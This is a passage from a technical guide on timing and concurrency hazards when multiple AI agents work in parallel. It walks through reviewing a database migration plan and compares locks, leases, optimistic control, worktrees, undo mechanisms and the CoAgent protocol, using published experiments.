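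Applying five guide words to each of the 73 pairs would produce 365 questions. Applying them only to the 15 conflict pairs produces 75, which take about 25 minutes at 20 seconds each. The reviewer can also cut the other questions in the extended guide-word table by asking about outside deadlines only for steps that have one, and about completion only for A2 and C4, which return before their work is done.

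### From pairs to loops

The last section used arrows between actors to judge a run that had already happened. Before a run, a pair of conflicting steps without a forced order can produce an arrow in either direction. If two actors share two such pairs, some interleaving produces a loop. When one step of the first actor conflicts with two steps of the second, it can run between them, after one and before the other. An interleaving that produces a loop also exists when the pairs involve two steps on each side, as in the canary run, where two stale reads did harm only together.

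If the customer corrects her address in the old application after B2 and before B4, there is an arrow from subagent B to the customer, because B2 copied the address before she changed it. There is also an arrow back to subagent B, because she changed the address before B4 deleted it. This loop represents the lost correction that the reviewer did not find by applying the guide words to each step of the plan.

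Making B4 wait for C4 does not break the loop, because her correction can still fall between B2 and B4. Reviewers who cross out each pair once its order is forced will miss this hazard, so they should keep those pairs in the drawing when looking for loops.

The database can break the loop with a rule, called a trigger, that copies every later change in *address* into *street* and *city* as part of the same operation. The trigger has to be in place before B2 starts to fill the columns, and B2 must read and write each row in one operation.

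The finished table covers all 15 pairs:

| Conflict pairs | What a bad order does | Forced order or guard |
|---|---|---|
| A2 with B2 and B4 | The backup contains half-changed rows or lacks *address* | B2 waits until A3 finds the copy finished |
| B2 with C1; new application with A2, B1, B2 and B3 | The new application shows orders without an address, or B2 overwrites a customer's correction | C1 waits until B3 has passed |
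| Old application with B4 | The old application looks for a missing column and fails | B4 waits until the cluster shows no running copy of the old application |
| Old application with B2, B3 and the new application | An order has no street or the wrong one | The trigger updates *street* and *city* |
| Old application with A2 | The backup lacks orders that arrive after the copy | None, but the approver should know this |
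| Old application with B1; new application with B4; B4 with C1 | Nothing that matters | None |

Three waits settle most of the pairs. They are the orders that the approver had assumed at 10:00, but now the software enforces them.

Every safeguard changes the plan, so the reviewer has to repeat the review after adding one. The trigger makes the old application write to *street* and *city*, so between C3 and C4 a page still open there could overwrite a correction that the same customer has just made in the new application. This is unlikely if the gap between C3 and C4 is kept to about a minute.

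A guard also reads data, so other writes can change its result. The approval for B4 required *street* and *city* to match *address* in every row. Once a customer corrects her street in the new application, which doesn't write *address*, the columns no longer match, and the guard would keep blocking B4 although nothing is wrong. The condition should skip rows that the new application has changed.

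Forced orders can form a loop. Suppose someone simplifies the second wait to "subagent C starts when subagent B has finished". Subagent B then waits at B4 for C4, while subagent C waits for subagent B to finish, so both wait forever. In the study by Lu and colleagues, 30 of the 31 deadlocks involved at most two resources, so a reviewer who checks the waits between each pair of actors should find most such mistakes.

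This example cannot show how well the procedure works, because whoever invents a plan already knows its faults. Nobody seems to have tested conflict-pair review on real agent plans. A team could test it by giving half its reviewers the plan with the conflict pairs and the other half only the plan, then comparing how many planted hazards each group finds.

### Simultaneous work in plants and aircraft

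Oil platforms and chemical plants had to manage overlapping work long before AI agents existed. When two jobs will share the same space or equipment, engineers hold a separate review of simultaneous operations, or SIMOPS. For example, one crew may weld while another opens a pipe that has contained gas. Many sites record the result in a grid that lists the same activities along both sides. Each cell marks a pair of activities as allowed, forbidden or allowed under stated conditions, such as a gas test every hour.

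Such a review has to catch conflicts like the one behind the 1988 disaster on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha. According to the public inquiry, a maintenance crew had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the next shift started the pump without knowing this. Gas escaped and ignited, and 167 people died. Removing the valve and starting the pump were a conflict pair, and the work permit system that should have forced an order between them failed.

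A SIMOPS grid compares whole jobs, such as "welding" and "opening a line", so engineers can prepare it once and reuse it for years. A shop could do the same for its agents. One cell might forbid altering a table while its backup is running. A new plan would then need a detailed review only for combinations that the grid doesn't cover. But a grid of jobs is too coarse to find the lost correction, because whether "migrating the table" and "taking orders" are safe together depends on which steps come first. The grid also compares only two activities at a time. It is hard to find published comparisons of how many more hazards SIMOPS reviews find than ordinary procedure reviews.

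The *STPA Handbook*, a guide to the hazard analysis method built around control actions, points out that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even when no component has failed. The same is true of the migration. *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) laid the foundation for extending the method to controllers that work as a team, such as people and machines that divide up roles, hand over authority and help one another.

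The resulting method, STPA-Teaming, has the analyst look for unsafe combinations of actions by several controllers, with particular attention to gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. Applied to the migration, these prompts might produce the following answers:

| Prompt | An answer from the migration |
|---|---|
| Gap | Nobody has the job of telling subagent B that the old application has stopped |
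| Overlap | B2 and the new application can both write *street* and *city* |
| Transfer | While customers move from one application to the other, both take orders |
| Mismatch | The approver believes a halt will stop the work, but the subagents have no step that checks for one |

Two of these answers concern a step missing from the plan. Conflict-pair review can easily overlook such a step because it compares only the steps the plan contains.

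The number of combinations is a problem for this method too. If the analyst asks only whether each of the 12 steps happens, there are already 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. STPA-Teaming therefore starts with abstract groups of combinations and uses software to help. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that fly as a team, the method found new causes of hazards. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the method's own developers analysed it. The study shows that asking about several controllers together can reveal additional causes, but not how many of those causes would ever lead to an accident.

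### When nobody knows what an agent will read

A conflict-pair review depends on its lists of reads and writes. A person can write these lists for the migration because each step is a known command. An agent that has to "find out why orders are failing" decides what to read as it goes, so nobody can list its reads in advance. Tool descriptions are a weak substitute. The automatic detector in the section on stale checks used them and caught only 25% of the exposed sequences in correct solutions.

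*S-Bus* describes a way to collect the list during the run. Agents share notes on a server, such as one on the database's design, and each agent writes its own note and reads the others. Whenever an agent fetches a note, the server records the note's name and version. When the agent saves its own note, the server compares every recorded version with the current one. If another note has changed, the server rejects the save, and the agent has to fetch the new version and try again. The check and the save happen under one lock, so no note can change in between.

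In the paper's example, four agents fix a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two of them read that the project uses the PostgreSQL database and prepare a migration script and some tests. Meanwhile, a third agent switches the project to SQLite. Without the check, the first two would save work for the wrong database and no error would appear. The check makes the server reject both saves, and the agents redo their work. They don't have to declare what they read, because the server builds their read sets from ordinary web requests.

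However, the server records only fetches, and agents often rely on notes they fetched earlier and still have in context. In 8,400 logged steps by GPT-4o-mini agents, only 26.1% of references to shared notes were accompanied by a fetch in the same step, with a range of 16% to 49% across projects. The server therefore keeps its record of fetches for the whole session. With this change, the record contained 99.8% of the notes that agents reported using.

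That 99.8% is based on the agents' own reports, which are unreliable. A person checked 400 pairs of a step and a note to see whether the agent had used the note, and found that 49% of the claimed uses were false. A language model acting as judge put the figure at 32%.

*S-Bus* concludes that the record covers less than 70% of the reads that mattered, but this doesn't follow from over-claiming alone. Suppose the agents claim 1,000 uses and the record lacks two of them. If only 514 of the claims are true and both missing uses are among them, the record still covers 512 of 514, or 99.6%. Real coverage could be lower if a note influenced an agent without appearing in its report. The test was also easy in one respect, because the agents shared only four notes, and a record that soon lists all four can hardly miss one.

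If a record lists too much, the server rejects work over changes that make no difference. In a test where four agents designed a data pipeline together, 590 of 639 saves relied on at least one outdated note when the server didn't enforce the check, compared with none of 638 when it did. But nobody measured whether the 590 saves led to a worse design. In a separate test with 600 runs, in which every agent had its own note, a language-model judge found all the results coherent with and without the check. When four agents all wrote to the same note, the judge found contradictions in every result with the check and in 86% without it, because the server made the agents retry until more of their conflicting changes were in the note.

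A reviewer can still use the idea before approving a plan. If the plan will run more than once, a trial run on a copy of the data shows what the agents fetch and change, and software can turn the log into read and write sets. This is better than asking the agents or searching their text for names of notes. The text search found only 7% of the uses the agents reported. A second language model that read the agents' output found between 59% and 77%, depending on the model, but these figures are also measured against the agents' unreliable reports.

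Agents may read different things in the real run than the plan predicted, so the plan should name its read and write sets broadly, for example "every file in the project" if an agent may search the project. The software that runs the agents should pause any call that goes outside these sets. Broad sets produce more conflict pairs to discuss, most of them harmless, but sets that are too narrow hide the dangerous ones. An approver short on time can use broad sets for reads and narrow ones for writes, because most software can limit writes more easily than it can trace what influenced a model.

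A record of fetched notes also misses phantoms, such as the bad canary. *S-Bus* lists phantoms among the errors it permits. To catch them, the read set has to include the list of notes, so that a new entry counts as a change.

### What model checking can show

A computer can go through 34,650 orders in moments, though a person cannot. A model checker, a program that explores everything a described system can do, doesn't need to list the orders because it examines states instead. When three agents have ten steps each, every agent has completed between zero and ten of them, so there are only 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 combinations of progress. The 5.6 trillion orders are different routes through these combinations. The migration has 125 combinations. The real number of states is higher, because the same progress can leave different data behind and because steps can fail and run again.

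The *S-Bus* tests show how quickly the number of states to check grows. With three agents, the checker explored 20,763,484 different states and found no rule violations. With four agents and tighter limits on versions and retries, it explored 2,811,301 states, again without a violation. *S-Bus* also gives a machine-checked proof for any number of agents, which rests on one basic assumption that the proof software could not verify.

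These results show that, in a simplified description of the server, no order of fetches and saves lets an agent save its work after a recorded note has changed. They don't prove that the server's actual code matches the description, though 884,110 attempted saves in tests on the S-Bus server and two established databases produced no corrupted state. They also don't cover reads that the server cannot see, or whether the agents' notes make sense together.

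A model of the migration would have the same limits. If the reviewer describes the 12 steps and the three waits but leaves out the customers, the checker would find no fault, because the correction that B4 deletes never happens in the model. If the reviewer describes B2 as a single instant, C1 can never find two columns with most rows still empty. The reviewer also has to write down what counts as harm, such as "no order may lose its delivery address". A clean result is convincing only to someone who has read the model and agrees with what it includes.

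Modeling and checking a plan is worthwhile mainly when its steps are known and it runs often. If an agent rewrites its plan halfway through, the model no longer matches the plan. If a model checker runs out of time before exploring every state, the remaining states are unchecked.

### What tests with controlled orders can show

A test runs the real software, so it needs no description of each step, but ordinary repeated runs tend to follow the same few orders. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010) solved part of this problem in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* by choosing the orders deliberately.

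A bug's *depth* is the smallest number of ordering conditions that are enough to trigger it. B4 overtaking C4 has depth 1, because one condition triggers it. The lost correction has depth 2, because the customer has to act after B2 has copied her address and before B4.

At the start of each run, their scheduler gives every thread a random priority and then always lets the highest-priority thread that can continue take the next step. To look for bugs of depth *d*, it also picks *d* − 1 random moments at which it moves the running thread to the bottom. With *n* threads that take at most *k* steps in total, one run finds a bug of depth *d* with a probability of at least

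1 / (n × k^(d−1)).

A bug of depth 1 appears whenever one particular thread has the lowest priority, which has a chance of 1 in *n*. Each further condition may require the scheduler to switch threads at one particular step, which multiplies the chance by 1/*k*.

Flipping a coin before every step to choose which thread runs would do much worse than the priority scheduler. If a bug appears only when one thread finishes 20 steps before another begins, the coin has to land the same way 20 times in a row, which has about a one in a million chance of happening. The priority scheduler finds such a bug in half of its runs.

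Burckhardt and colleagues compared their scheduler with a million runs under heavy load, the usual way to provoke races:

| Program | Depth of the bug | Found under heavy load | Guaranteed by the formula | Found by the scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical benchmark (FFT) | 1 | 6% of runs | 50% | 50% |
| Work queue | 2 | 0% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Component of a data system (Dryad) | 2 | 0% | 0.002% | 16.4% |
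| File compression (PBZIP2) | 2 | 0% | 0.01% | 70.1% |

The scheduler often did far better than the guarantee, because a bug usually has several triggers and the formula counts only one. It also found new bugs in two web browsers. For the guarantee, Burckhardt and colleagues assume that the tester already has input on which the bug can occur, and something must also detect the failure. They hypothesize that most bugs have a small depth, and their experiments and the figures from Lu and colleagues support this.

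With three agents of ten steps each, *n* is 3 and *k* is 30. A single run has at least a 1 in 3 chance of finding a hazard of depth 1, a 1 in 90 chance for depth 2, and a 1 in 2,700 chance for depth 3. If a plan has a hazard of depth 2, the chance that at least one of 270 runs fails because of it is at least 95%.

To use the method on agents, the test software has to hold back each tool call until the scheduler releases it. *Async-RBench* holds back subagents' results in a similar way. The guarantee is weaker than for threads, because an agent may not take the same steps each time. If the dangerous step appears in only half the runs, the chance of finding the hazard halves. The formula also needs an upper limit on the number of steps, which the tester can impose by stopping the agents after a fixed number of calls.

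The test also has to include customers. If a script plays one customer who corrects her address through the old application, the migration has four actors and 13 steps. By the formula, each run then has at least a 1 in 52 chance of triggering the lost correction, and about 155 runs give 95% confidence. If each run took half a minute, as the canary pair did, the test would last about an hour and a quarter and need a fresh copy of the database for every run. A shop that makes the same kind of change every week could justify that. For a plan that somebody wants to approve at 10:00 and start at once, checking the list of 15 pairs is more realistic.

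## Locks, separate copies and undo

The three waits in the migration work because the reviewer knew beforehand which steps had to come first. Agents that decide what to read and change as they go need protection that doesn't depend on knowing the order in advance. Database engineers and programmers have long used several kinds, and developers are now trying them on agents. Each kind prevents some harmful orderings but adds its own timing hazard, so a reviewer who requires one has to apply the guide words to it as well.

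### Locks

A lock gives an actor temporary control over a resource. Any number of actors can hold a *shared* lock on the same resource, which lets them read it. An *exclusive* lock lets its holder change the resource, and no other actor can hold any lock on that resource at the same time. An actor that asks for a lock it can't have yet has to wait.

Locks alone don't make a run serializable. If a clerk locks the stock sheet to read the number, releases the lock and takes a new one to save, the other clerk can still save in between. *Two-phase locking* prevents this by forbidding an actor that has released any lock from taking another. Each actor therefore has a moment when it holds every lock it will ever need. If an arrow in the precedence graph runs from X to Y, X released a lock before Y took it, so X's moment came before Y's. A loop would require X's moment to come before itself, so no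 loop can form. In the version that *CoAgent* tests, actors keep all their locks until they finish.

A database usually holds such locks for milliseconds, but an agent holds them while its model reasons. If each agent holds a lock for two minutes, at most 30 agents an hour can use the locked resource, however many are running. Agents also read widely, for example by searching a whole project, so they lock far more than they end up using.

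Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had agents of equal rank coordinate through a shared file. Each agent locked the file, checked what the others were doing and claimed a task. According to Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. If each agent holds the only lock for a fraction *f* of its working time, any number of agents can do the work of at most 1/*f* agents. This suggests that Cursor's agents held the lock for a third to a half of their working time, if nothing else slowed them down.

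Some agents also forgot to release the lock, crashed while holding it, or edited the file without taking it. Lin adds in a longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, that more prompting didn't help. A reviewer should therefore ask what enforces a lock. If the software that stores the file rejects changes from anyone without the lock, an agent that forgets to take it can't edit the file.

A lock that covers less causes less waiting. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents at Anthropic claimed tasks by adding a small text file with the task's name to the project. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program Git made the second pick another. An agent kept its claim for the whole task, but the others could work on different tasks. The claims didn't protect the code, and Carlini reports frequent merge conflicts.

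In the migration, subagent B could lock the orders table from B2 to B4. This would stop the customer from correcting her address between the two steps, but it would also stop everyone else from placing orders between 10:21 and 10:35, which is about 14 orders at one a minute. The guide word TOO LONG applies to the lock, relative to what the customers are doing.

### Deadlock between two agents

The same lock could also stop the migration completely if the new application has to read the orders table before it reports that it is healthy.

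1. Subagent B locks the table, fills and checks the columns, and waits at B4 until the old application has stopped.
2. Subagent C starts the new application, which tries to read the table and has to wait for subagent B's lock.
3. The new application never becomes healthy, so subagent C doesn't move the customers over and never reaches C4.
4. The old application keeps running, so subagent B keeps waiting and keeps its lock.

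Many databases check for actors waiting in a circle for one another's locks. That check would find nothing here, because subagent B is waiting for a step, not a lock. A reviewer therefore has to draw the plan's waits and locks in the same diagram.

In the canary case, *CoAgent* measured a deadlock that consisted only of locks:

| Time | Repair agent | Canary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Takes a shared lock on the whole list of deployments | Takes a shared lock on geo |
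| Before 16 s | Asks to change geo and waits for the canary agent | Asks to add geo-canary to the list and waits for the repair agent |
| About 16 s | Gets its lock and continues | Loses its work, because the detector picks it to give way |
| Afterwards | Repairs the three deployments and finishes | Starts again, waits for the repair agent to finish, then does all its work again |

The canary got the good image, but the canary agent was idle for about 21 seconds. The run took 53.1 seconds, slightly longer than running the agents one after another.

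Actors can avoid such circles by taking their locks in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, so that no actor waits for a lock that comes earlier than one it already holds. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) use this method when their software applies finished changes to files, which works because the software already has the list of files it will change. An agent that is still finding out what it needs can't sort its locks in advance.

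A fixed order also doesn't help when two actors hold shared locks on the same thing and both want to change it. If both clerks open the stock sheet with a shared lock, neither can save until the other releases theirs. A clerk who expects to make a change should take the exclusive lock at the start.

### Leases that run out too soon

A crashed agent can't release its lock, so locks are usually granted as *leases*, which expire after a set time, like those that ran out in the AWS outage. But a lease can also expire while its holder is still reasoning. In this invented example, two agents change the shop's routing setting under numbered one-minute leases.

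| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Agent 1 gets lease 33 and reads the setting |
| 10:01:00 | Lease 33 ends while agent 1 is still reasoning |
| 10:01:02 | Agent 2 gets lease 34 and reads the setting |
| 10:01:20 | Agent 2 saves its change |
| 10:01:30 | Agent 1 saves a change based on the old setting |

Agent 1 overwrites agent 2's work, which is the lost update the lock was meant to prevent. Checking the lease just before saving would only shorten the gap, because the lease could still expire between the check and the save.

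The routing service can close the gap if every request carries its lease number and the service rejects any request whose number is lower than the highest it has seen. Programmers call this number a *fencing token*, and it acts as a commit-time guard. The service has to record number 34 when agent 2 reads the setting, not only when it saves. Otherwise the service could accept a late change from agent 1 between agent 2's read and its save.

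A short lease is more likely to expire while the agent is reasoning, but a long one keeps others waiting longer if the agent crashes. The software that runs the agent can renew a short lease every few seconds, so renewal doesn't depend on the model. But it would also renew the lease of an agent stuck in a loop, so the plan needs a limit on the total lease time.

### Checking for conflicts at the end

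*Optimistic concurrency control* uses no locks. The software records what each actor reads and keeps the actor's changes in a private draft. When the actor finishes, the software checks whether anyone has since changed what the actor read. If nobody has, it applies the whole draft in one operation. Otherwise it discards the draft, and the actor starts again.

The check comes only after the agent has done all its work. In the canary case, the canary agent began by surveying the whole cluster, so each of the repair agent's three repairs changed something the canary agent had read. The canary agent failed the check at the end, lost about 32 seconds of work and started over. The run took 63.7 seconds, the slowest of the methods compared in *CoAgent*.

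Long tasks are the most likely to fail the check. By the formula in the section on stale checks, a 30-minute task whose read set changes every ten minutes on average has a 5% chance of passing, so it would need about 20 attempts, or ten hours. Splitting it into ten three-minute pieces, each checked separately, would cut the average to about 40 minutes. But other actors could then make changes between the pieces, and a customer's correction could again fall between B2 and B4. Yang and colleagues describe the same trade-off: short units of work shorten conflicts but add overhead, while long ones take more work to roll back.

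Cursor replaced its locks with a check of this kind, which rejected an agent's write if the state had changed since the agent last read it. Lin calls this simpler and more robust than locks, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. He attributes this to the lack of a hierarchy. The check may also have contributed, because a large change takes longer and touches more of the state, so it is more likely to be rejected.

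### Separate files and separate copies

In interviews for *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people who run several coding agents at once, 11 of 14 developers split tasks so that the agents wouldn't touch each other's output. The canary agents followed the same rule and still failed, because keeping writes separate doesn't protect the data an agent reads.

Some work is also hard to split. Carlini's agents were writing a C compiler, and each took a different failing test until they tried to compile the Linux kernel. Then all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler only a random selection, so that each agent met different bugs. Afterwards he still had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

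Another approach gives each agent its own copy of the project. Git can create these copies, called *worktrees*, and later merge the changes. Git compares both versions with the one they started from and combines the changed lines. If both agents changed the same lines, it reports a conflict, so merging prevents most lost updates.

A merge can be wrong even without a reported conflict, as in the CooperBench runs. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises research on merging that distinguishes four kinds of interference. The examples here are invented.

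| Kind | Example | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | Both agents rewrite the same line | The merge |
| Syntactic | Each version is valid code, but the combined file is not | Any program that reads the code |
| Build | One agent renames a function, and the other's new file uses the old name | An attempt to build the program |
| Semantic | One agent changes prices from pounds to pence, and the other adds a page that expects pounds | A test that uses both changes together |

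*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) studies the last kind. It combines changes that coding agents wrote separately and that merge without a conflict, then runs hidden tests on the result. Each agent worked from a copy that didn't contain the other's change, so its information was out of date by the time of the merge.

Test results can go stale in the same way. Suppose an agent tests its copy at 10:00, another agent's changes enter the main version at 10:02, and the first agent's changes follow at 10:03. Nobody has tested the two sets of changes together. A reviewer should require the tests to run on the merged version before anyone uses it.

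Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested how much separate copies help. Their system, CAID, which Yang and colleagues cite as evidence, has a manager agent that works out which parts of a project depend on others. The manager assigns a part only after everything it depends on has been merged. Each engineer agent works in its own worktree and runs the relevant tests before handing in its changes. If the changes conflict with the main version, the same engineer fetches that version and resolves the conflict. In the comparison runs, the engineers shared one workspace, and the manager only told them to stay out of one another's files. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

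| Task | One agent | Shared workspace | Separate worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a research paper's code (PaperBench) | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Write a software library (Commit0-Lite) | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

Instructions alone helped a little with the libraries, where existing files showed how the parts fit together, but not with the papers, where the manager had to work out the structure itself. The manager's choices mattered a great deal. In two CAID runs on one library, the code passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests, and in the worse run the manager never assigned the file that many others depended on. Eight engineers did worse than four on the libraries.

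Worktrees copy only the project's files, so two agents whose tests write to the same database can still interfere with each other. Nobody can usefully copy a live cluster, a customer's inbox or a payment service and merge the copies afterwards. Lin also found that hundreds of agents with separate copies on one machine still competed for the disk, and noted that Git and the build tool Cargo use shared locks internally.

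Merging can itself hold up the work. Cursor first had one agent check and merge every change, which created a bottleneck for hundreds of other agents. It also required every change to be fully correct, so a single small error stopped everyone while many agents tried to fix it at once and overwrote one another's work. Cursor dropped both rules and accepted a small, steady number of errors, and it recommends a final clean-up before release. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 changes an hour.

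Jarred Sumner also left the repairs until the end when he used agents to translate more than half a million lines of Bun, the tool he created for running JavaScript programs, into Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes him on how he ran 64 agents in four worktrees and banned slow commands. After two days the translation was complete but didn't compile, and the agents then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

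These accounts come from interested parties. Cursor and Anthropic sell coding agents, and *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) discloses that Anthropic owns Bun. None of them ran the same project with fewer agents for comparison. Their tolerance for errors also suits code, which someone can repair before release, but a plan that sends payments or deletes a database column has no stage for repairs before its actions take effect.

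### What undo can and cannot reverse

When a conflict is discovered after a change has been made, the remaining option is compensation, a later action that reverses or offsets the effect. Compensation must be prepared before the change, because many changes destroy the information needed to reverse them. *CoAgent* therefore gives every tool that makes changes three parts. The first saves the information needed for the reversal, the second makes the change, and the third can restore the earlier state.

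| Effect | Reversal | What the reversal leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Change the number of running copies of a program | Set the previous number | Requests that failed in the meantime |
| Apply a new configuration to a cluster | Apply the saved old one | Anything the program did under the new one |
| Delete a database | Restore the saved structure and rows | The loss of changes made after the saving |
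| Send an email or a payment | None | An apology or a refund is a new action |

An undo can lose other changes if the agent saved its copy too early or if someone else has changed the same value since. If the agent saves the orders table at 10:20 and deletes a column at 10:35, restoring the saved table loses any corrections made in those 15 minutes. If an agent raises the number of copies from three to five and a colleague then raises it to eight, an undo that sets it back to three erases the colleague's change. A safe undo restores three only if the value is still five, and does the check and the change in the same operation.

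CoAgent deletes the saved material once the agent's work is final. If the new application crashed an hour after B4, the copy of *address* would already be gone. A reviewer should check whether the means of undoing a step will last as long as a fault could take to appear.

Chen, Dong and colleagues tested common ways of undoing changes to files. In 15 trials based on five failures, they had a scripted agent make a mistake, tried to undo it and checked whether the work could continue. Git's ordinary commands for restoring files left a median of 73 differences, because they don't touch files that Git isn't tracking, and the work could not continue in any trial. Also deleting the untracked files solved the problem in 12 trials, but not in those where the agent had changed a file's permissions. Cordon restored everything in all 15 trials.

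Cordon does this by keeping an agent's file changes in a shadow copy that only the agent can see. It holds back messages and other outside effects, as Atomix does. Chen and colleagues state the rule for making a task's effects final as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

Cordon may commit task *T* only if three conditions hold. The task must be valid under the current constraints *C*, which are what the user wants, what the agent may do and what the system's policy allows. Its outside effects *E* must not have been sent yet. The software must also be able to undo the local writes *W* and deletions *D*. Cordon judges all the steps of a task together, so it can stop an agent that reads a password in one step and puts it into a message three steps later.

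Cordon stopped the harm in all 45 staged tasks with such risks, while existing types of defence stopped it in 14. The researchers built the tasks around the kinds of fault that Cordon checks for, and the tasks didn't test interference between agents. None of the nine detailed conditions behind the rule checks whether the data the agent read are still current, so a plan that relies on Cordon to undo mistakes still needs version or predicate guards.

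### The CoAgent protocol

Locks make agents wait, and a check at the end discards their work. *CoAgent* tries to avoid both by telling an agent what has changed and letting it repair its own plan. Its protocol works as follows:

1. Before the agents start, the software gives each one a rank. The final result should be the same as if they had worked one after another in that order.
2. Every tool call declares what it reads and changes.
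3. When an agent reads something, the software shows it the changes made so far by agents of lower rank and hides those made by agents of higher rank.
4. Changes take effect at once. If a lower-ranked agent makes its change after a higher-ranked one, the software undoes the later-ranked change, applies the other and then puts them back in rank order. It can skip this when the later-ranked change simply replaces the value.
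5. When a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has read, the software adds a message to the second agent's context. That agent decides whether the change affects its plan, and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value.
6. A change that nobody can reverse, such as a payment, waits until every lower-ranked agent has finished.

Messages travel only from lower-ranked to higher-ranked agents. Suppose two agents each have to set their own service's memory to half of the other's, and both services start with 8 gigabytes. If each agent heard about the other's changes, the first would set 4, the second 2, the first 1, and so on without end. If the first agent ranks lower, it sets 4, the second sets 2, and both stop because the first doesn't hear about the second's change.

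In the canary case, the repair agent had the lower rank. When it repaired geo, the software notified the canary agent of the new image. The canary agent changed only the image field in its deployment. The canary was correct 6.4 seconds after the repair.

*CoAgent* compared five ways of running its ten pairs of colliding tasks:

| Method | Speed compared with running in turn | Time for the canary pair | Canary's image |
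|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1.00 | 50.2 s | Good |
| Parallel, no coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 s | Bad |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | 53.1 s | Good |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 63.7 s | Good |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 s | Good |

Locks and optimistic control produced correct results far more often than the 13% seen without coordination, but they lost the speed advantage of running agents in parallel. Locks deadlocked 0.81 times per trial on average. Optimistic control discarded an agent's work 0.95 times per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill) as running the agents in turn. CoAgent used 1.15 times as many tokens as running in turn, and its results were correct about 5% less often.

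The comparison puts the two older methods at a disadvantage because all ten pairs are designed to collide. When agents seldom touch the same things, they rarely have to wait for locks, and the final check rarely fails. The researchers also wrote their own versions of both methods and stopped a trial after five failed attempts.

The guarantee depends on the model's judgement, because an agent that receives a message has to recognise whether the change matters and repair exactly the steps that relied on the old value. In five of the 100 trials, the agent got the message and misjudged it. The model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap one, and stronger models may do better. With 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The collision usually mattered in these pairs, but in ordinary work most messages would concern harmless changes, and an agent that has dismissed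 twenty of them might also dismiss one that matters. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

The protocol also assumes that every change goes through a tool with a declared read and write set. A command line allows almost any action, so *CoAgent* adds a second agent that can inspect the system but not change it, and that builds tools on request. Over 71 cluster repair tasks, it built 25 tools and found a working way to undo the changes made by each of the 12 tools that made any. Agents with these tools solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for agents with an ordinary command line. This shows that such tools are practical, but the tasks ran one after another, so the experiment did not test for races.

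Customers in the migration don't use CoAgent's tools, so nobody would tell subagent B about a corrected address. Holding back irreversible steps adds another hazard, because the approval for a payment may go out of date while the payment waits for lower-ranked agents. The software should therefore check the approval again when it releases the payment.

### When parallel work pays for its hazards

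Running the agents in turn is the standard against which all these methods are judged, and it needs no locks, merges or messages between agents. A reviewer can estimate what parallel work would gain. Suppose it is *s* times as fast as running in turn, a harmful order occurs with probability *q*, and the team then restores the starting state and runs everything in turn. With the serial run as the unit of time, the expected duration is

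1/*s* + *q*.

Running tasks in parallel and repeating the failures saves time only if the failure rate *q* is less than 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the parallel speedup. *CoAgent* measured a speedup of 1.5 without coordination, which puts the limit at about 33%. Its colliding pairs failed 87% of the time, so this approach would take 1.54 times as long as running them in turn, plus the time needed to restore the state after failures.

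This estimate assumes that somebody notices the failure, and nobody did in the canary run. If an unnoticed fault would take hours to repair, the acceptable value of *q* is far below 33%. For an irreversible step, the time saved is rarely worth any avoidable risk.

Separate copies don't always save time. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, CAID took about 15% longer than a single agent to reproduce the papers, at roughly twice the cost, and more than twice as long to write the libraries, at roughly four times the cost. Geng and Neubig explain that the engineers work at the same time, but their changes still have to be merged and tested one after another. CAID did score about six points higher. A single agent given twice as many steps improved only slightly or did worse, so the extra effort alone probably doesn't explain the higher score.

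Parallel work helps most when the tasks are already separate, like the independent failing tests in Carlini's project. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes choosing the protection according to how the subagents depend on one another. Subagents with unrelated tasks each get their own resources and run freely. Subagents that build one thing together get separate branches and merge regularly. Subagents that try rival solutions get isolated environments, and the system keeps only the best result. The whole system did 10.6% better than other agents on benchmarks, but that figure doesn't show how much this way of choosing protection contributed.

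The migration fits none of these groups well, because each subagent needs the others to finish particular steps. Once the three waits are in place, only B1, which looks up the table's columns, and A4, which notes that the backup is done, can overlap with another subagent's work. The parallel plan therefore saves a few seconds at most. One agent could do A1 to A4, B1 to B3, C1 to C4 and then B4 in almost the same time, with no subagents to coordinate. It would still have to wait for the backup to finish and the old application to stop, and it would still need the trigger, because customers keep changing their orders while it works.
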